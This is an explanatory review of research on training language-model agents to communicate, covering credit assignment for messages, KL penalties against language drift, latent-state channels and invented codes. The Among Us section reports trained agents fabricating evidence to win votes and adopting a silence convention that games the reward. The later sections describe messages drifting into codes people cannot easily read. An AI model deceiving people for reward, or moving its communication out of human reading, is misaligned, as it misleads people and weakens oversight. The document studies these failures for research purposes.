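Training both agents raised the German score by 8.2 points, while training the listener alone raised it by 6.1. Letting the speaker change as well added only 2.1 points, and the English lost more than half its score. Good communication did not require this drift. The language-model reward, which favors English that a separate model assigns high probability, raised both the German and English scores. Fluent English can still mean the wrong thing. In Lee and colleagues' example, a sentence about democracy would earn this reward in place of one about two elephants and a lion. The image reward, which favors messages that match the captioned picture, recovered a little more of the English.

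In a later remedy, Lu and colleagues train a copy of the agent on the task for a while, have the original imitate the copy's messages, and repeat the cycle. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) found that fine-tuning on reward changed sentence structure more than any other method it compared. A KL penalty for moving away from the speaker's pretrained distribution limited the drift in both structure and meaning.

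A short calculation shows what such a penalty can do. With a fixed listener, the speaker maximises E[R(m)] − λ KL(φ ‖ φ₀), where R(m) is the expected reward for message m and φ₀ is the pretrained speaker. The best policy is

φ(m) ∝ φ₀(m) exp( R(m)/λ )

If two messages get the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the pretrained model, so the penalty breaks ties between labellings with equal task reward. If the pretrained model writes one message 1,000 times less often than another, the two become equally likely only if the rare message's reward is higher by λ ln 1000 ≈ 6.9λ. That is 0.69 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.07 at λ = 0.01, so under a weak penalty, quite small gains in reward can make a rare message as likely as a common one.

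### Training listening and speaking separately

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues encountered this problem in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it in English and vote to eject someone. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting the imposter. Each player is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with PPO, an actor-critic method.

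The loss adds two communication signals to the game's reward. For listening, the game repeatedly asks each crewmate whom it would vote for, and training raises the probability of the right answer:

L_listen = −log π(q | h)

where q is a vote for the true imposter and h is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. For speaking, let B be the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities of voting for the true imposter. The speaker's reward is

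r_speak = B after the message − B before it

A message that raises the probability two crewmates each assign to the truth from 0.25 to 0.45 receives a reward of 0.4. This reward counts only changes towards the truth, whereas Jaques and colleagues' influence reward would count a large change of mind in either direction.

The base model won less than 20% of games, and so did a version with 7 billion parameters. Training on the game's reward alone raised the win rate considerably, but crewmates remained poor at finding the imposter. Even a model that had already learned to identify imposters soon went back to voting for every player with equal probability. The game's reward is a weak signal for learning to vote because a crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote wrongly and win. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply, and adding the speaking reward raised it slightly further,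 to about twice the rate with the game's reward alone. The pretrained speakers were already sharing their suspicions, so training mostly had to improve how the models listened.

The agents started with English but did not always keep using it. When Sarkar and colleagues set the KL penalty too low, discussions turned into random tokens and performance stopped improving. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing and eject whoever spoke. This strategy won almost every game against an imposter that didn't know the convention. Keeping one crewmate's weights fixed prevented the convention from forming, because that crewmate went on talking and reading as before.

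The final crewmates spoke readable English, but they sometimes invented evidence to get the real imposter ejected. They did this because the speaking reward depends on whom the listeners suspect, so a false report that points to the imposter is rewarded as much as a true one.

### Speakers with a frozen listener

In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, Chaudhuri and Ghosh (November 2026) train the speakers but freeze the listener. Two to six speakers each see one view of a scene, read a question about it, and write a message of at most 60 words without seeing the other messages or the answer options. The listener sees no images and must choose an answer based on the messages. Every role uses the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B in the main experiment, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights that the speakers share.

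For each question, training samples K = 4 sets of messages. The reward for set k is the listener's probability of the correct answer:

R_k = p_listener(correct answer | question, options, messages in set k)

The method has no critic. The average reward of the four sets serves as the forecast, so this is a policy gradient but not actor-critic training:

A_team = (R_k − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

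Chaudhuri and Ghosh compare three ways to turn this into an advantage for speaker i. Joint credit gives every speaker the team's figure:

A_joint = A_team

Removal credit adds a bonus for how much the reward falls when the listener doesn't get speaker i's message:

A_removal = A_team + λ (R_k − R_k without i's message) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of those differences and λ is a weight. Substitution credit compares the message with those that the same speaker wrote in the other three sets, keeping everyone else's messages fixed:

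A_sub = R_k − average of R_k with i's message replaced

Suppose the four sets earn 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so A_team for the best set is about 1.6. In that set, one speaker gave the decisive fact and the other sent a useless message, so it makes no difference whether the listener gets the second message, a replacement or nothing. Joint credit gives both speakers 1.6. Removal credit raises the first speaker's figure but leaves the second's at 1.6, so it still reinforces the useless message. Substitution credit gives the second speaker zero, as COMA's baseline would.

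The update then limits how far each step can move the speaker:

L = −E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ)A ) ] + β KL(speaker ‖ pretrained speaker)

ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and β is 0.02. Some variants instead use one ratio per message, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. Others don't divide by the standard deviation of R. The table covers all eight variants, tested on 677 questions that need at least one view. Untrained speakers scored 28.7%, and a single model that saw every view scored 38.7%.

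| Variant | Credit | Ratio | Accuracy (%) | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Joint | Token | 34.7 | 48.6 |
| GSPO | Joint | Message | 32.2 | 50.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | Joint | Token, unscaled | 27.6 | 138.8 |
| Leave-one-out | Removal | Token | 35.2 | 108.0 |
| GSPO + leave-one-out | Removal | Message | 34.0 | 52.4 |
| Dr. GRPO + counterfactual | Removal | Token, unscaled | 33.8 | 133.9 |
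| C3 | Substitution | Token | 21.9 | 131.7 |
| Leave-one-out, wider question pool | Removal | Token | 27.2 | 29.3 |

The best variants closed about 60% to 65% of the gap to the model that saw everything. Removal credit beat joint credit by half a point, which amounts to three or four questions. Its messages ran to 108 words because the training reward didn't penalise length. Among the variants that kept to 60 words, plain joint credit did best.

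The poor result for substitution is hard to explain. Apart from scaling, all three rules push a speaker in the same direction on average, because the amounts they subtract don't depend on the message being evaluated. They differ in noise, and substitution was the least noisy in the example. Chaudhuri and Ghosh conclude that comparison with alternative messages is actively harmful. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on one variant whose messages also grew to twice the permitted length. The comparison may also have been too rough, since it used only three substitutes per message.

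The ranking changed on a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, where joint credit led. On one test set, speakers trained with joint credit scored 36.8% after training on one pool of questions and 30.7% after training on another, compared with 31.3% for untrained speakers. The choice of training questions therefore mattered more than the credit rule.

The last row of the table shows that a bad choice of questions can undo the training. The wider pool includes questions that the listener can answer without any view. On these questions, speakers earned reward even for messages that contributed nothing, and their messages shrank to 29 words. Accuracy on the questions that needed a view fell back to about the untrained level.

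Chaudhuri and Ghosh also fine-tuned speakers to imitate their own successful messages, but this worked less well than reinforcement learning, raising accuracy only to about 31%. One round of this training made no difference on the questions that require several views. Half of those questions had no successful attempt to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning could still use the differences between better and worse failures.

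Freezing the listener removes one source of change during training. The other speakers are still learning, but a given set of messages always has the same value. Speaker and listener also can't invent a private code together, because the listener's interpretation of a word like "left" stays fixed. A speaker could still exploit the listener's quirks. The experiment partly checks for this, because the speakers trained with a listener that answered immediately, while the accuracies in the table come from one that reasoned first. The gains carried over on Qwen3-VL-8B. On InternVL3.5-8B, speakers trained with removal credit scored below untrained speakers on one test set when the listener reasoned first, so part of what they had learned was specific to how their training listener answered.

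A frozen listener also can't learn to combine reports. In one case, three speakers described the same two tennis courts as blue, red and green. Each description was accurate for that speaker's view, but the listener counted four courts. If only the speakers were trained, they would have to learn to describe objects in ways that others can match across views.

### Paying for information

Few other studies give messages their own credit. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works up to May 2026 and tagged them by the unit that receives reward or credit. That unit is the whole agent in 23 of the 48 tagged works, the role in ten, the agent that delegates work in eight, the turn in five and the message in two. Only one of those two, C3, the source of the substitution rule above, compares a message with alternatives.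 The collection is selective, so these counts don't measure the whole field, but they suggest that there is little evidence on how to assign credit to messages. The problem grows with the length of a run, and Zhang cites an industrial system whose training runs reach 1,500 steps.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, avoid the problem by training on a task where they can calculate what each message is worth. Their system, CoSIR, gives each agent part of a table of ratings, and the team must choose the option with the highest total. An evaluator works out the probability that each option is best, given what an agent knows. A message is worth

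value = Σ log₂( p after / p before ), summed over the listeners

where p is the probability of the correct option. A rating that raises p from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits, and one that everybody already knows is worth nothing. A request earns credit for what a truthful answer would be worth.

This value depends on what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the message, so a speaker doesn't lose credit when a listener ignores it. A separate reward trains listeners to use the messages they receive. CoSIR also closes the loophole that let the *Among Us* crewmates lie. It gives a statement positive credit only if the statement is correct and the speaker had seen or heard evidence for it, and it penalizes fabrication. True statements never lose credit for their information, even when they temporarily mislead listeners, as reporting a winning option's one bad rating might.

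Real conversations don't consist of countable table entries, so Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven natural-language tasks they had not been trained on. All three models improved on every task and had higher total scores than the same models trained only on the final outcome. This is encouraging evidence that skills in sharing and requesting information can carry over from an artificial task.

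### Messages without words

Language models can also exchange internal states instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that these states, unlike the learned vectors of CommNet, come from large pretrained networks, and that they are hard to reuse without damaging what the models can already do. DiffMAS, the system in *Learning to Communicate*, passes on the key–value cache, the vectors that a transformer stores for the text it has processed. Four agents work in sequence as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each adds its vectors to a shared record, and the solver writes the answer.

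DiffMAS does not use an actor-critic loss. It trains on worked solutions with the ordinary supervised loss

L = −log p(correct output | question, shared record)

so it has no reward, no critic and no sampled message to reinforce. How far the error travels is unclear. The method section describes gradients passing back through every agent, but the caption to the overview diagram has the first three agents run without gradient updates and trains only the solver's added weights. On the second description, the listener learns to read the record while the speakers learn nothing about what to put in it.

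The shared record does have an advantage if gradients pass between agents. When each agent overwrites a single message vector and every step scales the gradient by at most ρ < 1, agent j of K receives at most ρ^(K−j) of the last agent's gradient. At ρ = 0.5, the first of four agents receives at most an eighth. If agents add to a record instead of overwriting it, the solver can read every agent's contribution directly, so the gradient avoids this repeated shrinking.

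The fairest available comparison is with agents that exchange text and fine-tune on the same examples. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | DiffMAS | Fine-tuned text agents |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.8% | 81.2% |

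Without fine-tuning, the text agents scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, so learning the task explains the whole gain there. The AIME 2025 difference is only two of 30 problems. The leads on the two larger tests are better evidence for DiffMAS, but they don't isolate the channel's effect, because the comparison changes both the form of the messages and how the agents trained. The text agents learned from single-agent examples and never trained as a team.

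Latent messages are also hard to check by reading. In one example, agents using an untrained latent channel received a question about rectangular boxes, and the solver set to work on a tetrahedron. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) keeps a link to text with the loss

L = L_task + λ_S L_sep + λ_A L_align

The separation term trains the receiver to respond differently to the right message than to one from another task. This uses the swapping test for listening as a training signal. The alignment term trains the receiver to produce output close to what it would have written after reading the sender's plan in words. A person can read that plan, but the vectors may contain other information even when the outputs match.

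### Do text messages stay readable?

Language models' messages can become unreadable even when nobody trains the models' weights. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models treated a fictional alien. One model could see the alien's symptoms, and the other had the manual. The pairs wrote English and usually succeeded when they had 2,000 characters per round, but they invented codes when they had only 150 and could discuss conventions between rounds. One GPT 5.4 pair used "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone near all six faces, starting from the left. Average perplexity, a measure of how unlike English the messages were, rose from 320 to 1,700. Pairs that couldn't discuss conventions generally failed under the 150-character limit, and two weaker open-weight models developed no codes.

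This limits what a KL penalty can guarantee, because the penalty compares the trained speaker with the original model in the same context. If the conversation already contains an agreed code, the original model may also give that code a high probability, so using it adds little to the penalty.

These codes were easier to pass on than those of small networks trained together. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one partner with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Success rose from 84.8% to 97.0% of rounds with one GPT 5.4 code, but fell from 93.9% to 54.5% with one from Claude Opus 4.7. How closely a code resembled English didn't seem to determine whether newcomers could use it. Newcomers could also ask what a symbol meant, which a network limited to a fixed set of meaningless symbols can't do.

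*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests individual words instead of whole messages. Agents apply each term to the same events, and the procedure certifies the terms on which they rarely disagree. Restricting decisions to certified terms cut disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% between fine-tuned language models. Repeating the test can detect later drift. But the test only measures agreement between the agents tested, so two models that had both swapped "left" and "right" would pass. Testing them with a person or a model from outside the team would reveal the swap.
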